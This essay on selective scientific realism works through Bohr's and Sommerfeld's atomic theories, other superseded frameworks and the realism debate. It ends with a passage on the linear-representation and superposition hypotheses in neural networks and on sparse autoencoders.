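Another puzzle was that glowing hydrogen gives off light at only certain frequencies. The visible ones fit a formula that Johann Balmer found in 1885, now usually written as

ν = R(1/2² − 1/n²), with n = 3, 4, 5 and so on.

R is the *Rydberg constant*, measured as 3.290 × 10¹⁵ per second. Nobody knew why the formula worked or why R had this value.

### Deriving the Rydberg constant

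Bohr (1913), in *On the Constitution of Atoms and Molecules*, made two main assumptions:

1. An atom has certain *stationary states*, in which it gives off no light and its electrons obey ordinary mechanics. Ordinary mechanics does not apply to jumps between these states.
2. When an atom jumps to a state of lower energy, it emits light of a single frequency ν, and the energy it loses is hν.

He also needed a rule for choosing the orbits. In its simplest form, the rule is that the electron's angular momentum (its mass times its speed times the radius of its orbit) is a whole number n times h/2π. For an electron of mass m and charge e at distance r from a hydrogen nucleus, this gives

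mv²/r = e²/r² and mvr = nh/2π.

The first equation says that the electrical attraction keeps the electron on its circle. Together they give a speed of v = 2πe²/(nh). The electron's total energy is −mv²/2, so

E = −2π²me⁴/(n²h²).

A jump from orbit n₁ to orbit n₂ therefore emits light of frequency

ν = (2π²me⁴/h³)(1/n₂² − 1/n₁²).

This is Balmer's formula when n₂ = 2, and the factor in front is the Rydberg constant. Bohr calculated it as 3.1 × 10¹⁵, about 6% too low, and he attributed the difference to errors in the measured values of e, m and h. Modern values give 3.290 × 10¹⁵. He also expected further series of lines in the far ultraviolet and infrared, with n₂ = 1, 4, 5 and so on, and physicists later found them.

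This derivation was not very convincing on its own, since Bohr knew which formula he wanted. Vickers (2012), in *Historical Magic in Old Quantum Theory?*, quotes John Norton's complaint that Bohr departed arbitrarily from Planck's theory. Bohr first assumed that a captured electron emits n quanta of light at half the frequency of its final orbit, whereas Planck's theory would have used the full frequency. Bohr said the half was a natural choice because the electron's frequency of revolution starts at zero, but Norton thought its only justification was that it gave the right result.

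Later in the same paper, Bohr gave a better reason for the half. He replaced it with an unknown number c and considered very large orbits, where neighbouring orbits are nearly alike. Ordinary electrodynamics works well for slow vibrations, so the light from a jump between two such orbits should have the same frequency as the electron's motion around the nucleus. In his equations the light's frequency is 2c times the electron's, so c must be 1/2.

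The frequency of the emitted light is close to the electron's orbital frequency only for large orbits. In a jump from n = 100 to n = 99, the light's frequency is within 2% of the electron's frequency on either orbit. In a jump from n = 2 to n = 1, the light has a frequency of 0.75R, while the electron circles at 0.25R before the jump and 2R after it.

Bohr noted that he could also take Balmer's formula as given and derive only the value of R. He developed this version in a lecture in Copenhagen in December 1913, published as *On the Spectrum of Hydrogen*. Balmer's formula and the rule for jumps imply that the states have energies −hR/n². For large n, a jump to the next state down emits light of frequency 2R/n³. In ordinary mechanics, an electron that needs energy W to escape goes round ω times a second, where ω² = 2W³/(π²me⁴). If we put W = hR/n² and set the two frequencies equal,

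4R²/n⁶ = 2h³R³/(π²me⁴n⁶), so R = 2π²me⁴/h³.

Norton pointed out that this derivation assumes orbits only when they are very large. Otherwise it assumes only that the atom has states with definite energies, which is also true in quantum mechanics. He calls this kind of argument, which infers a theory from observations and some general assumptions, a *demonstrative induction*. In *Science and Certainty*, he uses the idea to explain how physicists could become nearly certain of quantum discontinuity.

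This supports selective realism. Vickers worries that the large orbits are false too, but that seems a minor problem, because in quantum mechanics an electron in a highly excited atom can behave for a while much like a particle on an orbit, and the frequencies still agree. The assumption of orbits is therefore approximately true in the only place Bohr's argument uses it.

### Ionised helium

In the 1890s Williamina Fleming discovered a series of unfamiliar lines in the light of the star Zeta Puppis. Every second line matched one of hydrogen's, so astronomers thought they came from an unusual form of hydrogen. In 1912 the British spectroscopist Alfred Fowler produced the same lines in a tube containing hydrogen and helium.

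Bohr credited the lines to helium atoms that had lost one of their two electrons. The helium nucleus has twice the charge of hydrogen's, which multiplies the energies by four. Jumps to the fourth orbit then give

ν = 4R(1/4² − 1/n²) = R(1/2² − 1/(n/2)²).

Even values of n give hydrogen's lines, and odd values give the extra lines between them.

Fowler objected that the measurements didn't quite fit. The constant for these lines was 4.0016 times hydrogen's, not 4 times. Bohr replied that he had treated the nucleus as fixed, when in fact the nucleus and the electron both circle their common centre of mass. To correct for this, we divide each Rydberg constant by 1 + m/M, where M is the mass of the nucleus. A hydrogen nucleus is 1,836 times as heavy as an electron and a helium nucleus is 7,294 times as heavy, so the ratio should be

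4 × (1 + 1/1836)/(1 + 1/7294) = 4.0016.

Fowler accepted that this agreed with his measurements. According to *The spectrum of He+ as a proving ground for Bohr's model*, a history page from the American Institute of Physics, Einstein heard of the result at a conference in 1913 and said, "The theory of Bohr must then be right." The success also depended on Fowler's careful measurements. The two sets of wavelengths published in 1897 would have given ratios of 4.0010 and 4.0001.

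The prediction is impressive because Bohr had no number to adjust. But Vickers points out that Bohr justified the correction by picturing the electron and nucleus moving on real orbits, and asks whether it makes sense without them. It does, because although orbits helped Bohr find the correction, quantum mechanics contains it too. The energy of two particles divides into a part for the motion of the whole atom and a part for their motion relative to each other, whether or not the particles have definite paths.

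### Sommerfeld's formula

A good spectroscope shows that hydrogen's red line is two lines close together, which Bohr's theory did not explain. In 1916 the German physicist Arnold Sommerfeld extended the theory to elliptical orbits. He limited their shapes with a second whole number, k, which runs from 1 to n. The orbit is a circle when k = n and a thinner ellipse when k is smaller.

In Newton's mechanics all the orbits with the same n have the same energy. Sommerfeld added special relativity, in which an electron becomes heavier as it speeds up. On a thin ellipse the electron passes close to the nucleus at high speed, so the effect is larger. The ellipse itself slowly turns, and the energy becomes

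E = −(hR/n²)[1 + (α²/n²)(n/k − 3/4) + …].

Here α, about 1/137, is the electron's speed on Bohr's smallest orbit divided by the speed of light. For n = 2, the term n/k − 3/4 is 5/4 when k = 1 and 1/4 when k = 2. The two levels therefore differ by α²hR/16, which splits the red line by about one part in 42,000.

Friedrich Paschen measured the splitting in ionised helium, where it is 16 times as large. He wrote to Sommerfeld in 1916 that his results "agree everywhere most beautifully with your fine structures". Planck compared Sommerfeld's achievement to the discovery of Neptune, which astronomers had found by calculating where an unseen planet must be.

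In 1928 Paul Dirac published a quantum theory of the electron that took full account of relativity. When Charles Galton Darwin and Walter Gordon solved his equation for hydrogen, they got Sommerfeld's formula with j + 1/2 in place of k. Here j is the electron's total angular momentum in units of h/2π, and j + 1/2 runs from 1 to n, as k does. The two formulas agree in full, not only in the first terms shown above. Yet j includes *spin*, a built-in angular momentum of half a unit that Sommerfeld knew nothing about, and Dirac's electron does not move on an ellipse.

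Dirac's and Sommerfeld's theories predict the same energies but differ in other ways. Loinger, in *Dirac's Fine-Structure Formula for an "Abnormally High" Nuclear Charge*, notes that Dirac's theory allows more lines than Sommerfeld's, and that experiments show the extra ones. Vickers (2018), in *Disarming the Ultimate Historical Challenge to Scientific Realism*, cites the historian Helge Kragh's finding that physicists considered six versions of Sommerfeld's theory between 1916 and 1926, with different rules about which jumps occur. None of them fitted the observations perfectly.

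### Cancelling errors or shared symmetry?

Many physicists have thought that Sommerfeld was simply lucky. Ralph Kronig called the agreement "perhaps the most remarkable numerical coincidence in the history of physics". The usual explanation is that Sommerfeld left out both the electron's wave nature and its spin, and that the two errors cancel.

We can test this by correcting one error at a time. Erwin Schrödinger in effect did so in 1925, when he worked out a relativistic wave equation without spin. It gives Sommerfeld's formula with l + 1/2 in place of k, where l runs from 0 to n − 1. For n = 2, the values of n/(l + 1/2) are 4 and 4/3. They differ by 8/3, whereas Sommerfeld's two values of n/k differ by 1, so the splitting is too large by a factor of 8/3. Schrödinger withdrew the paper, as he recalled in a 1956 letter quoted in Suslov's *The "Sommerfeld Puzzle" and Its Extensions*. Adding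 spin raises or lowers l + 1/2 by 1/2, which makes it a whole number, like k.

The physicist Lawrence Biedenharn argued in 1983 that the agreement comes from a symmetry the two theories share. Sommerfeld had simplified his problem by using a rotating frame of reference, in which the turning ellipse stands still. Biedenharn found a matching transformation of Dirac's equation that makes the spin disappear in much the same way.

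In 2012 Vickers thought selective realists almost certainly could not explain Sommerfeld's success, but in his later paper he uses Biedenharn's work to argue that they can. He says the turning of the orbit plays the same role in Sommerfeld's theory as spin does in Dirac's, and that each follows automatically from making the theory relativistic. He also rejects the claim that two errors cancel, because nobody can take spin out of Dirac's equation to see what the rest would predict.

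Cancelling errors still seem to explain the numbers better. Some particles, such as the pion, have no spin, and Schrödinger's discarded equation describes them. Sommerfeld's theory leaves out spin, so it would give the same formula for a pion as for a heavy electron. That formula would be wrong for the pion, even if we ignore nuclear forces. It is right for electrons because they have spin.

Vickers also says that Sommerfeld's derivation works equally well if we add half a unit to each of his conditions on the orbits. This is true of Bohr's original energy levels, where the halves only change how we number the states. But once we include relativity, adding the halves gives Schrödinger's wrong formula.

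Biedenharn's comparison helps explain why the formulas look alike. Sommerfeld's, Schrödinger's and Dirac's formulas all have the same form and differ only in the number in place of k. That form comes from combining relativity with an electrical attraction that falls off as the square of the distance, which all three theories do. Sommerfeld was lucky that the right number was a whole number.

The symmetry may matter less than Biedenharn thought. Suslov shows that approximate methods like Sommerfeld's give exact energies for a class of forces, most of which have different symmetries. The debate continues. *The Sommerfeld-Dirac Paradox Reexamined* (Gunther, 2025) argues that Sommerfeld made no mistake and that the two formulas are different approximations that share some values.

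### What failed

Bohr's theory gave the wrong energy for removing an electron from helium, which has two. He pictured the electrons on opposite sides of a ring, each with one unit of angular momentum. Their repulsion reduces the effective nuclear charge on each from 2 to 1.75. Removing an electron from hydrogen takes 13.6 electronvolts (eV), so removing both from helium should take 2 × 1.75² × 13.6 = 83.3 eV. Removing the second takes 4 × 13.6 = 54.4 eV, which leaves 28.9 eV for the first. The true figure is 24.6 eV. By 1919, physicists were measuring this energy to check Bohr's theory, as in *An experimental determination of the ionisation potential for electrons in helium*. More complicated orbits did not solve the problem, and it was still open in 1925.

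The orbit theory also failed to explain the *anomalous Zeeman effect*. A magnetic field splits some spectral lines into three, which the theory could explain, but it splits many others into more complicated patterns. Physicists had known about these patterns since the late 1890s, so they were a problem for the theory from the start. Physicists could explain them properly only after the discovery of spin in 1925.

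The theory also got the angular momentum of hydrogen's lowest state wrong, even though it got the energy right. Bohr gave the electron one unit of orbital angular momentum, but in quantum mechanics it has none. Nobody knew this until Schrödinger published his wave equation in 1926.

In 1922 Otto Stern and Walther Gerlach sent silver atoms through an uneven magnetic field, and the beam split in two. The beam splits because of the spin of silver's outer electron, which has no orbital angular momentum. Physicists at the time took the result as support for the orbit theory, which gave that electron one unit of orbital angular momentum that could point either along the field or against it.

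### What lasted

Physicists still accept that atoms have discrete states, and that the frequency of the light from a jump between them is the energy difference divided by h. They still expect quantum theory to agree with classical physics for very large orbits. They dropped the definite paths, the use of ordinary mechanics within a stationary state, and the idea that n measures angular momentum.

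The first two of these lasting ideas had support from outside the hydrogen atom. Walther Ritz had found that each frequency in the spectra of many elements is the difference between two numbers from a list. We should expect this if each number is the energy of a state divided by h, whatever the electrons are doing in that state. Bohr made this argument in 1915 in *On the quantum theory of radiation and the structure of the atom*, where he also noted that his derivation of the Rydberg constant required no assumption about how elongated the orbit is.

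Part of the orbit picture survived in a weaker form. In Bohr's theory an orbit's width is proportional to n², and quantum mechanics keeps roughly the same growth for the electron's average distance from the nucleus. Bohr used the n² rule to explain why astronomers had seen 33 lines of Balmer's series in stars when nobody had seen more than 12 in the laboratory. An atom with n = 33 would be about a thousand times as wide as a normal one, so it would fit only in a very thin gas.

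### How firmly Bohr believed it

Bohr described parts of his 1913 argument as having a "preliminary and hypothetical character", and wrote that there could be "no question of a mechanical foundation" for his calculations. He offered the angular momentum rule only as a simple interpretation, in symbols borrowed from ordinary mechanics, of a result he had already derived. The rule, which textbooks often present as one of his basic postulates, turned out to be wrong about hydrogen's lowest state.

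His caution affected how he worked. He dropped his assumption that an atom emits several quanta at once when he decided it was unlikely, and looked for another way to derive the same energies. This led him to the argument about large orbits. The preface to *The Theory of Spectra* records that in 1922 he described his 1913 derivation as containing the "first germ" of his *correspondence principle*. He used that principle to work out which jumps occur and how bright their lines are, and Werner Heisenberg drew on it when he created quantum mechanics in 1925. *Bohr's First Theories of the Atom* (Heilbron, 1985) describes Bohr's method as finding where accepted theories fail and exploiting the failures.

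But Bohr was less cautious about one of his two main assumptions, that ordinary mechanics holds within stationary states. Sommerfeld's success made this assumption harder to doubt. In a January 1926 letter that Vickers quotes, Bohr told the Swedish physicist Carl Oseen that the exact match between theory and experiment had led physicists to rely on mechanics so crudely for so long.

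## Why some results lasted, and whether anyone could have known

Physicists kept some results of Bohr's theory but dropped some of its assumptions, and the same happened with the four older theories. The table compares the five cases. Its last column is about whether anyone could have seen, while scientists still accepted a theory, why its results would last.

| Framework | False posit | What lasted | Why it worked | Where it failed | Could anyone have seen the reason at the time? |
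|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caloric | Heat is an indestructible fluid | Carnot's theorem, the speed of sound, the freezing point of water under pressure | Measured numbers stood in for the fluid, and entropy passes through an ideal engine as Carnot thought heat did | Heat from friction; engines working over a wide range of temperatures | For the speed of sound, yes; for Carnot's theorem, not until about 1850 |
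| Phlogiston | Burning bodies release a substance | Burning, rusting and breathing are one kind of change, and smelting reverses it | Bodies gain oxygen where chemists thought they lost phlogiston | The weights of metals and their calxes | Partly: Lavoisier picked out two lasting claims in 1783, but he already had a rival theory |
| Epicycles | The planets move around a stationary Earth | The planets' directions and the relative sizes of their orbits | One of each planet's two circles was really the Earth's orbit | The Moon's apparent size; Mars, by 8 arcminutes | Not until Copernicus |
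| Ether | Light is a vibration of an elastic solid | The bright spot, the reflection formulas, the drag coefficient | Any wave makes the spot, and electric fields obey the same equations at a glass surface | The missing longitudinal waves and the missing ether wind | For the drag coefficient, yes, from the early 1870s |
| Bohr's atom | Electrons follow definite orbits | The energy levels and the Rydberg constant | The derivation needs only discrete energies and agreement with ordinary mechanics for very large orbits | The helium atom; many magnetic splittings | Partly: by 1915 Bohr knew that the orbit's shape did not matter |

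### Five sources of success

Sometimes a result lasted because it didn't depend on the false assumption. Fresnel's calculation of the bright spot requires only that waves add and cancel, and Laplace's formula for the speed of sound requires only that air warms when compressed. We can trust such results well beyond the cases scientists have tested, provided the remaining assumptions are sound.

In other cases the equations matched the true ones, although they described the wrong things. Fresnel's reflection formulas are the clearest example, and Carnot's waterfall is another. Carnot thought that heat fell through an engine as water falls, but the quantity that falls is entropy. The work done by an ideal engine equals the entropy it passes on multiplied by the difference in temperature, just as the work from a waterfall equals the weight of the water multiplied by the height it falls. The engine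 running between 373 K and 273 K passes on 2.68 J/K of entropy across a drop of 100 K, which gives 268 J of work.

When equations from a false framework match those of a better theory, they can be trusted only in the cases where the two match. The equant, for instance, matches Kepler's laws closely only when an orbit is nearly circular. Its error grows roughly with the square of the eccentricity, so the error is several times larger for Mercury than for Mars.

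Caloric theory relied heavily on measured numbers, including Laplace's ratio of 1.4 for air and James Thomson's figure for steam. A measured number holds only for the thing measured. Helium's ratio is about 1.67, so using air's ratio would make the speed of sound in helium about 8% too low. Laplace's formula still works for helium, but someone has to measure helium's ratio first.

A theory can also fit the data because parts of it can be adjusted to match. Ptolemy moved the Moon's epicycle closer to and farther from the Earth to get the Moon's directions right, and chemists who gave phlogiston a negative weight could choose whatever value matched their measurements. Such a fit is no reason to trust the theory about anything it was not fitted to. Ptolemy's model, for example, implies that the Moon should sometimes look almost twice as wide as at other times, which it does not.

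Finally, errors can cancel, as they probably did in Sommerfeld's formula, which fails for particles without spin. When a result depends on errors canceling, we have no reason to expect it to hold in a new case, where the errors may have different sizes.

We cannot tell from a result's accuracy which of these explanations is correct. Fresnel's coefficient matched Fizeau's measurement only roughly, but it follows from a general fact about light and motion. Sommerfeld's formula fitted Paschen's measurements far better, even though Sommerfeld seems to have been lucky.

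### Choosing with hindsight

We can sort the cases this way because we know the theories that came later. In *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism*, the philosopher Kyle Stanford (2003) argues that selective realists need "prospectively applicable" criteria for identifying the essential parts of a theory. Scientists could have applied such criteria to past theories at the time, and could apply them to their own theories now. Stanford thinks realists have no such criteria and choose the essential parts of old theories partly by looking at the new ones.

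His evidence is that leading scientists misjudged what their own theories needed. Maxwell argued in 1873 that energy travelling between bodies must reside in some material medium. If Psillos is right that the ether's material nature played no part in the wave theory's success, Maxwell was wrong about which parts of the theory were essential. Lavoisier likewise found it difficult to conceive of the effects of heat without a real, material fluid.

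Stanford's other example is the German biologist August Weismann, who argued in 1892 that hereditary material must divide unequally as an embryo grows. He reasoned that cells with the same material could not develop differently. But nearly all the cells in a body carry the same genes, and they develop differently because they use different ones.

Stanford builds a new pessimistic induction from these cases. He argues that scientists have often been wrong about which parts of a successful theory were responsible for its success, so we should not trust ourselves to make the same judgement about present theories.

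Stanford makes a similar argument against structural realism, using Francis Galton's law of ancestral inheritance from the 1890s. Galton thought that a child's hereditary material comes directly from all its ancestors, with a quarter from each parent, a sixteenth from each grandparent, and so on. Genetics gives the same average predictions for some populations, but it doesn't use these fractions to describe how inheritance works. Stanford argues that if this counts as structure surviving, structural realists are promising only that old equations will reappear somewhere in later science.

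Stanford is right that scientists' confidence is a poor guide, but Maxwell, Weismann and Lavoisier were all confident because they could not see how else to explain the facts. Other scientists did better when they had other grounds for their judgement. Veltmann and Mascart declined to endorse Fresnel's dragged ether because the same material would have had to drag the ether at several speeds at once. Bohr had a second way of deriving the Rydberg constant. These examples are few, and we also chose them with hindsight, but they suggest that scientists can learn more from a conflicting measurement or a second derivation than from trying to imagine alternatives.

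Stanford developed his point about imagination in a 2006 book. *Small-r realism* explains that he worries less about rival theories that philosophers invent than about ordinary scientific theories that people have "not yet managed to conceive of". Scientists often accept a theory after eliminating the rivals they know about, but this works only if they have already thought of the true theory. In 1824, for example, Carnot could not have compared the conservation of heat with the second law of thermodynamics, because nobody had thought of the second law.

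Norton disagrees with Stanford's general pessimism, arguing that the evidence for a particular theory should count for more than the failures of other theories. It would be absurd, for example, for a chemist to doubt that burning uses oxygen because phlogiston theory failed. But he agrees that we can reliably identify the lasting parts of a theory only in retrospect. He and Jonathan Bain traced theories of the electron from J. J. Thomson's work in 1897 to modern particle physics and found that the electron's Hamiltonian, a mathematical expression for its energy, stayed very stable. Thomson had no reason then to single it out, and he had good evidence for other parts of his theory that did not last.

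### Realist replies

Selective realists have tried to meet Stanford's demand. Vickers (2016), in *Towards a realistic success-to-truth inference for scientific realism*, proposes that confidence in a theory's working assumptions should rise with each risky prediction that succeeds and fall with each one that fails. His example is Immanuel Velikovsky, whose fanciful theory of the solar system's recent history led him to predict correctly in 1950 that Venus is hot.

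Vickers supposes that we start out 20% confident in Velikovsky's assumptions. He puts the chance of a hot Venus at 80% if they are true and 45% if they are false. After the success, our confidence should be

(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.45 × 0.8) = 0.31.

Velikovsky's correct prediction that Venus is hot is weak evidence for his assumptions, because Venus might easily have been hot even if they were false. He also expected Mars to be hot, and it isn't. If the chance of a cool Mars is 10% when his assumptions are true and 90% when they are false, our confidence in them falls from 31% to about 5%.

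Scientists can use this method without knowing whether a theory will last. It implies that the failure with the helium atom should have weakened physicists' belief in orbits even while the success of Sommerfeld's formula strengthened it. But the method assigns confidence to a whole set of assumptions, and someone still has to decide which assumptions belong in the set. Vickers acknowledges that philosophers still dispute whether anyone can make that decision before a theory changes. *Second Level Evidence for Future Proof Science*, which also defends realism, notes that novelty, risk and inessentiality are all matters of degree, so we often cannot use the no-miracles argument to identify the safe claims.

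In the book chapter *What is future-proof science?*, Vickers (2022) judges a claim by who accepts it rather than by the evidence itself. He holds that a claim will last if the relevant scientific community is large, international and diverse, and at least 95% of it would call the claim a scientific fact. According to Vickers, scientists have never overturned a claim that met these conditions.

Norton objects that agreement among scientists is only a sign of good evidence, and that Vickers underestimates the remaining chance of error. The ether is also a counterexample to Vickers's rule, unless nineteenth-century physicists were too few or too alike for their agreement to count, or more than 5% of them would have declined to call the ether a fact. The rule may well help outsiders decide what to believe about an old question, but it is much less useful to people working on a new theory, because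 they have to decide what to rely on long before 95% of their colleagues agree.

### Missing failures and base rates

The five cases cannot show how often a false framework produces lasting results, because they are famous for having done so. Suppose historians know of ten false frameworks that left something valuable behind. Those ten would look the same whether scientists had tried 20 false frameworks or 2,000. Ten successes in 20 would be a good reason to persevere with a doubtful framework, but ten in 2,000 would be a very poor one.

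Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, apply Peter Lewis's point about base rates to the no-miracles argument as well as the pessimistic induction. They imagine a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test that detects every case but also comes out positive for 5% of healthy people. If 1,000 people take the test, it will be positive for the one who is ill and for about 50 who are not, so someone who tests positive has about a 2% (1 in 51) chance of being ill. If 100 of the 1,000 people were ill, the same test would give 100 true positives and 45 false ones, and the chance would be 69%.

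In the same way, we cannot tell how likely a successful theory is to be true unless we know how common true theories are among those scientists consider. Magnus and Callender think this leaves realists with a dilemma. If realists know how common true theories are, they must have some other way of recognising true theories and do not need the no-miracles argument. If they don't know, they have to assume that true theories are fairly common, which their opponents deny. Counting only the theories that mature sciences accept does not help, because scientists chose those theories largely for their success.

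Philosophers disagree about how much this objection weakens the no-miracles argument. Henderson (2017), in *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy*, replies that the objection wrongly treats a theory as a random draw from a population. *The 'No Miracles Argument' Does Not Commit The Base Rate Fallacy* (2019) argues that realists defend only well-established theories, so the base rate among theories in general is irrelevant. But Dyck (2023), in *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy*, finds Psillos's defence of the argument inadequate and sees little hope for a purely probabilistic version.

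Henderson has a point, since scientists do not choose theories at random. But then the case for a theory depends on how scientists arrived at it and what evidence they have. This is close to the view of Magnus and Callender, who recommend arguing about particular things, such as atoms, from the evidence for them, without relying on the general record of science.

### Miasma and vortex atoms

In the middle of the nineteenth century, many British doctors thought that rotting matter gives off *miasma*, a poison in the air that causes cholera and other diseases. William Farr, who was in charge of statistics at the General Register Office, reasoned that miasma should thin out with height. He proposed that the cholera death rates c and c′ at two heights e and e′ above the Thames are related by

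c/c′ = (e′ + a)/(e + a),

where a is a constant. If a were 10 feet, for example, a district 10 feet above the river would have twice the death rate of one at 30 feet.

The formula matched the deaths in London's districts very closely, and a medical officer in Liverpool found the same pattern there. The chemist Robert Angus Smith shook samples of air with distilled water and found the most organic matter in the parts of Manchester with the highest death rates.

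Tulodziecki (2016), in *Against Selective Realism(s)*, argues that these predictions depended on three assumptions: that rotting matter causes disease, that it hangs in the air, and that the air carries it to people. Germ theory kept none of them, so she concludes that selective realism fails here. A realist could reply that a weaker assumption explains Farr's pattern, namely that whatever causes cholera comes from filth and is more concentrated in low-lying places. This is roughly true, because cholera spreads through water contaminated with sewage, and low-lying parts of London tended to have dirtier water. But this reply is easy to make only if you already know that water spreads cholera. Farr's formula would also have underestimated the danger to a town on a hill with a contaminated well.

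In 1867 William Thomson suggested that atoms are vortices in the ether, tied in knots, after seeing how stable his friend Peter Guthrie Tait's smoke rings were. Each chemical element would be a different kind of knot. According to *Kelvin's Vortex Theory of the Atom*, Thomson said that the infinite variety of knots was "more than sufficient to explain the allotropies and affinities of all known matter". That variety was a weakness, because it could match any list of elements.

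Tait spent ten years making a list of knots to compare with the elements. Thomson had given up the vortex theory of atoms by 1890, as nLab's *On Vortex Atoms* recounts, but Tait's work began the mathematical study of knots. His tables lasted because facts about knots do not depend on what atoms are made of, which is also why physicists could not learn anything about atoms from them.

### Four tests to apply in advance

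A result can last even when nobody knows which parts of its theory are true. Testing a result is therefore easier than finding the general criterion Stanford asks for, and scientists can use at least four tests without knowing the true theory.

One test is to look for a second derivation that does not use the doubtful assumption. Fresnel's drag coefficient passes, because it also follows from the way a water-filled telescope must tilt. The second derivation has to avoid the assumption, not just reword it. Clapeyron's 1834 version of Carnot's argument, for instance, still relied on the conservation of heat. The test can also reject good results. Carnot's theorem would have failed it in 1824, because the only known proof relied on that same false assumption.

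Scientists can also test a prediction of a new kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* traces this idea to John Herschel and Whewell, who valued such predictions because anyone can adjust a hypothesis to fit known facts. The new prediction should depend on the part of the theory that is in doubt. The Liverpool figures supported Farr's pattern but could not show whether air or water was responsible, since low districts might have had worse air and worse water. In 1854 the London doctor John Snow compared houses that were in the same districts but bought their water from two different companies. The air was the same, but the rate of cholera deaths was more than eight times as high in houses supplied from the sewage-polluted part of the Thames.

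A baseline shows how well we could do without the theory. Velikovsky's success with Venus is unimpressive because a guess would have had nearly the same chance of being right. We can try to test a flexible theory by fitting it to something we know to be false, such as the square orbit for epicycles.

The last test is to work out where a result would become unreliable if the doubtful assumption were false. For example, James Thomson's assumption that heat is conserved hardly matters for his ice engine but causes a serious error for a steam engine. Calculating such limits usually requires at least a rough idea of the alternative, which Thomson could have got from Joule. Even without the calculation, stating a doubtful assumption, as Thomson did, helps other people see what to check.

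## Superposition and linear features: what is assumed and why

We know how all five historical cases turned out, but we don't yet know how two working hypotheses that guide much of the research on neural networks will turn out. The first is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent features as directions in activation space. Olah was defending this hypothesis when he brought up caloric. The second is *superposition*, which holds that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap.

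### From neurons to directions

The idea of meaningful directions is older than today's language models. In 2013, researchers using networks that turned each word into a list of numbers found that taking the list for "king", subtracting the list for "man" and adding the list for "woman" gives roughly the list for "queen". According to *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), Alain and Bengio showed in 2016 that simple linear classifiers could detect objects such as cats and dogs from the activations of image networks, and that this became easier in deeper layers.

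Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) generalized such findings in *Zoom In*. They were studying InceptionV1, an image classifier, and proposed that features are the basic units of neural networks and correspond to directions. They called this speculative and compared themselves to Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept two of them, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. They thought a strong claim was worth stating even if it might turn out to be wrong, as Schwann's third did.

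Most of the neurons the team studied seemed to respond to one understandable thing, such as a curve at a particular angle. Others were *polysemantic*, responding to several unrelated things. One neuron responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and the team found no subtle property that these share.

Olah and colleagues also found a neuron that detected cars by looking for windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network had no dedicated car neuron and spread the car feature over several neurons that mainly detected dogs. They called this superposition, and suggested that it frees neurons for more important tasks. It does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

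Polysemantic neurons alone do not prove that a network uses superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three other possible causes of polysemanticity. For example, two features might lie at right angles to each other but diagonally to two neurons, so that both neurons respond to both features even though the features don't overlap. Some researchers argued in late 2026 that the field had misdiagnosed superposition.

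### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied networks so small that they could choose the features themselves. The input x is a list of features. Each is usually zero, and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. The network compresses x into a shorter list h and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

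Each column of the weight table W is one feature's direction. Multiplying h by Wᵀ compares it with every feature's direction, as the cat probe compared a text's activations with the cat direction. The list b contains adjustable constants, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′, counting errors on important features more heavily.

The team trained the network to squeeze five equally important features into two dimensions, with each feature active 5% of the time. The five directions formed a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, and the others are 144° apart. For directions of length 1, the overlap is the cosine of the angle, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for the others. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, and b is zero, then

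WᵀWx = (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31)

x′ = (1, 0.31, 0, 0, 0.31).

ReLU removes the two largest errors because they are negative. If one feature is active, with a strength anywhere between 0 and 1, the pentagon's average squared error is then 0.06, compared with 0.20 for a network that gives two features a dimension each and ignores the other three. Without ReLU, the pentagon's error would be 0.50. Elhage and colleagues point out that a purely linear network never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions.

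The network can reduce the small errors too, by making b negative and the directions longer. For example, if every entry of b is −0.45 and the directions have length 1.20, a single feature of strength 1 comes out as 1 and the other four as 0. But this also makes weaker features come out too weak.

The output is wrong when two features that are not neighbours are active together. If features 1 and 3 both have strength 1, their directions add up to an arrow that points along direction 2. The compressed list h is then the same as if feature 2 alone were active with strength 0.62, so no later layer could treat the two cases differently. With the settings above, the output contains feature 2, which was not active, and neither feature 1 nor feature 3.

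This rarely matters if the features are rarely active. We can split the average error by the number of active features:

average error = P₀L₀ + P₁L₁ + P₂L₂ + …

P₂, for instance, is the chance that exactly two features are active, and L₂ is the average error in that case. If each of the five features is active 5% of the time, 77% of inputs have no active feature, 20% have one, and 2% have more. If each is active half the time, 81% of inputs have two or more. When the team made every feature always active, the trained network kept the two most important and dropped the rest.

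Real layers have thousands of dimensions, which leaves room for a huge number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves that if at most k of m features are active at once, roughly k² log m dimensions are enough to read out every feature linearly. If k stays fixed, doubling the number of dimensions roughly squares the number of features that fit. But if each feature has a fixed chance of being active, adding features also increases how many are active at once. For that case, Elhage and colleagues derive a limit on the number of features that grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions, although the limit is higher when features are active less often.

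Researchers at several other organisations, including OpenAI and DeepMind, soon reproduced the main results. We can therefore be confident that small networks use superposition when their inputs consist of rare, independent features and their only task is to reconstruct them. Elhage and colleagues thought that language models face similar conditions, since many of the things these models learn about appear less than about once in a million words. Their argument is plausible, but it relies on analogy, as did William Thomson's argument from smoke rings to atoms.

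### Sparse autoencoders

If both hypotheses are true, a layer's activations are the sum of a few directions from a very long list. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that tries to recover the list. It takes the activations a and computes

f = ReLU(Ea)

a′ = Df.

The list f has many more entries than a, and each column of D is a candidate feature direction. Training adjusts E and D to reduce a loss with two parts:

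loss = |a − a′|² + λ × (number of non-zero entries in f).

The first part penalises inaccurate rebuilding. The second adds λ for every direction used, which pushes the autoencoder to rebuild each set of activations from as few directions as possible. Training works by small adjustments, but a count changes only in whole numbers, so researchers often penalise the sum of the entries in f instead.

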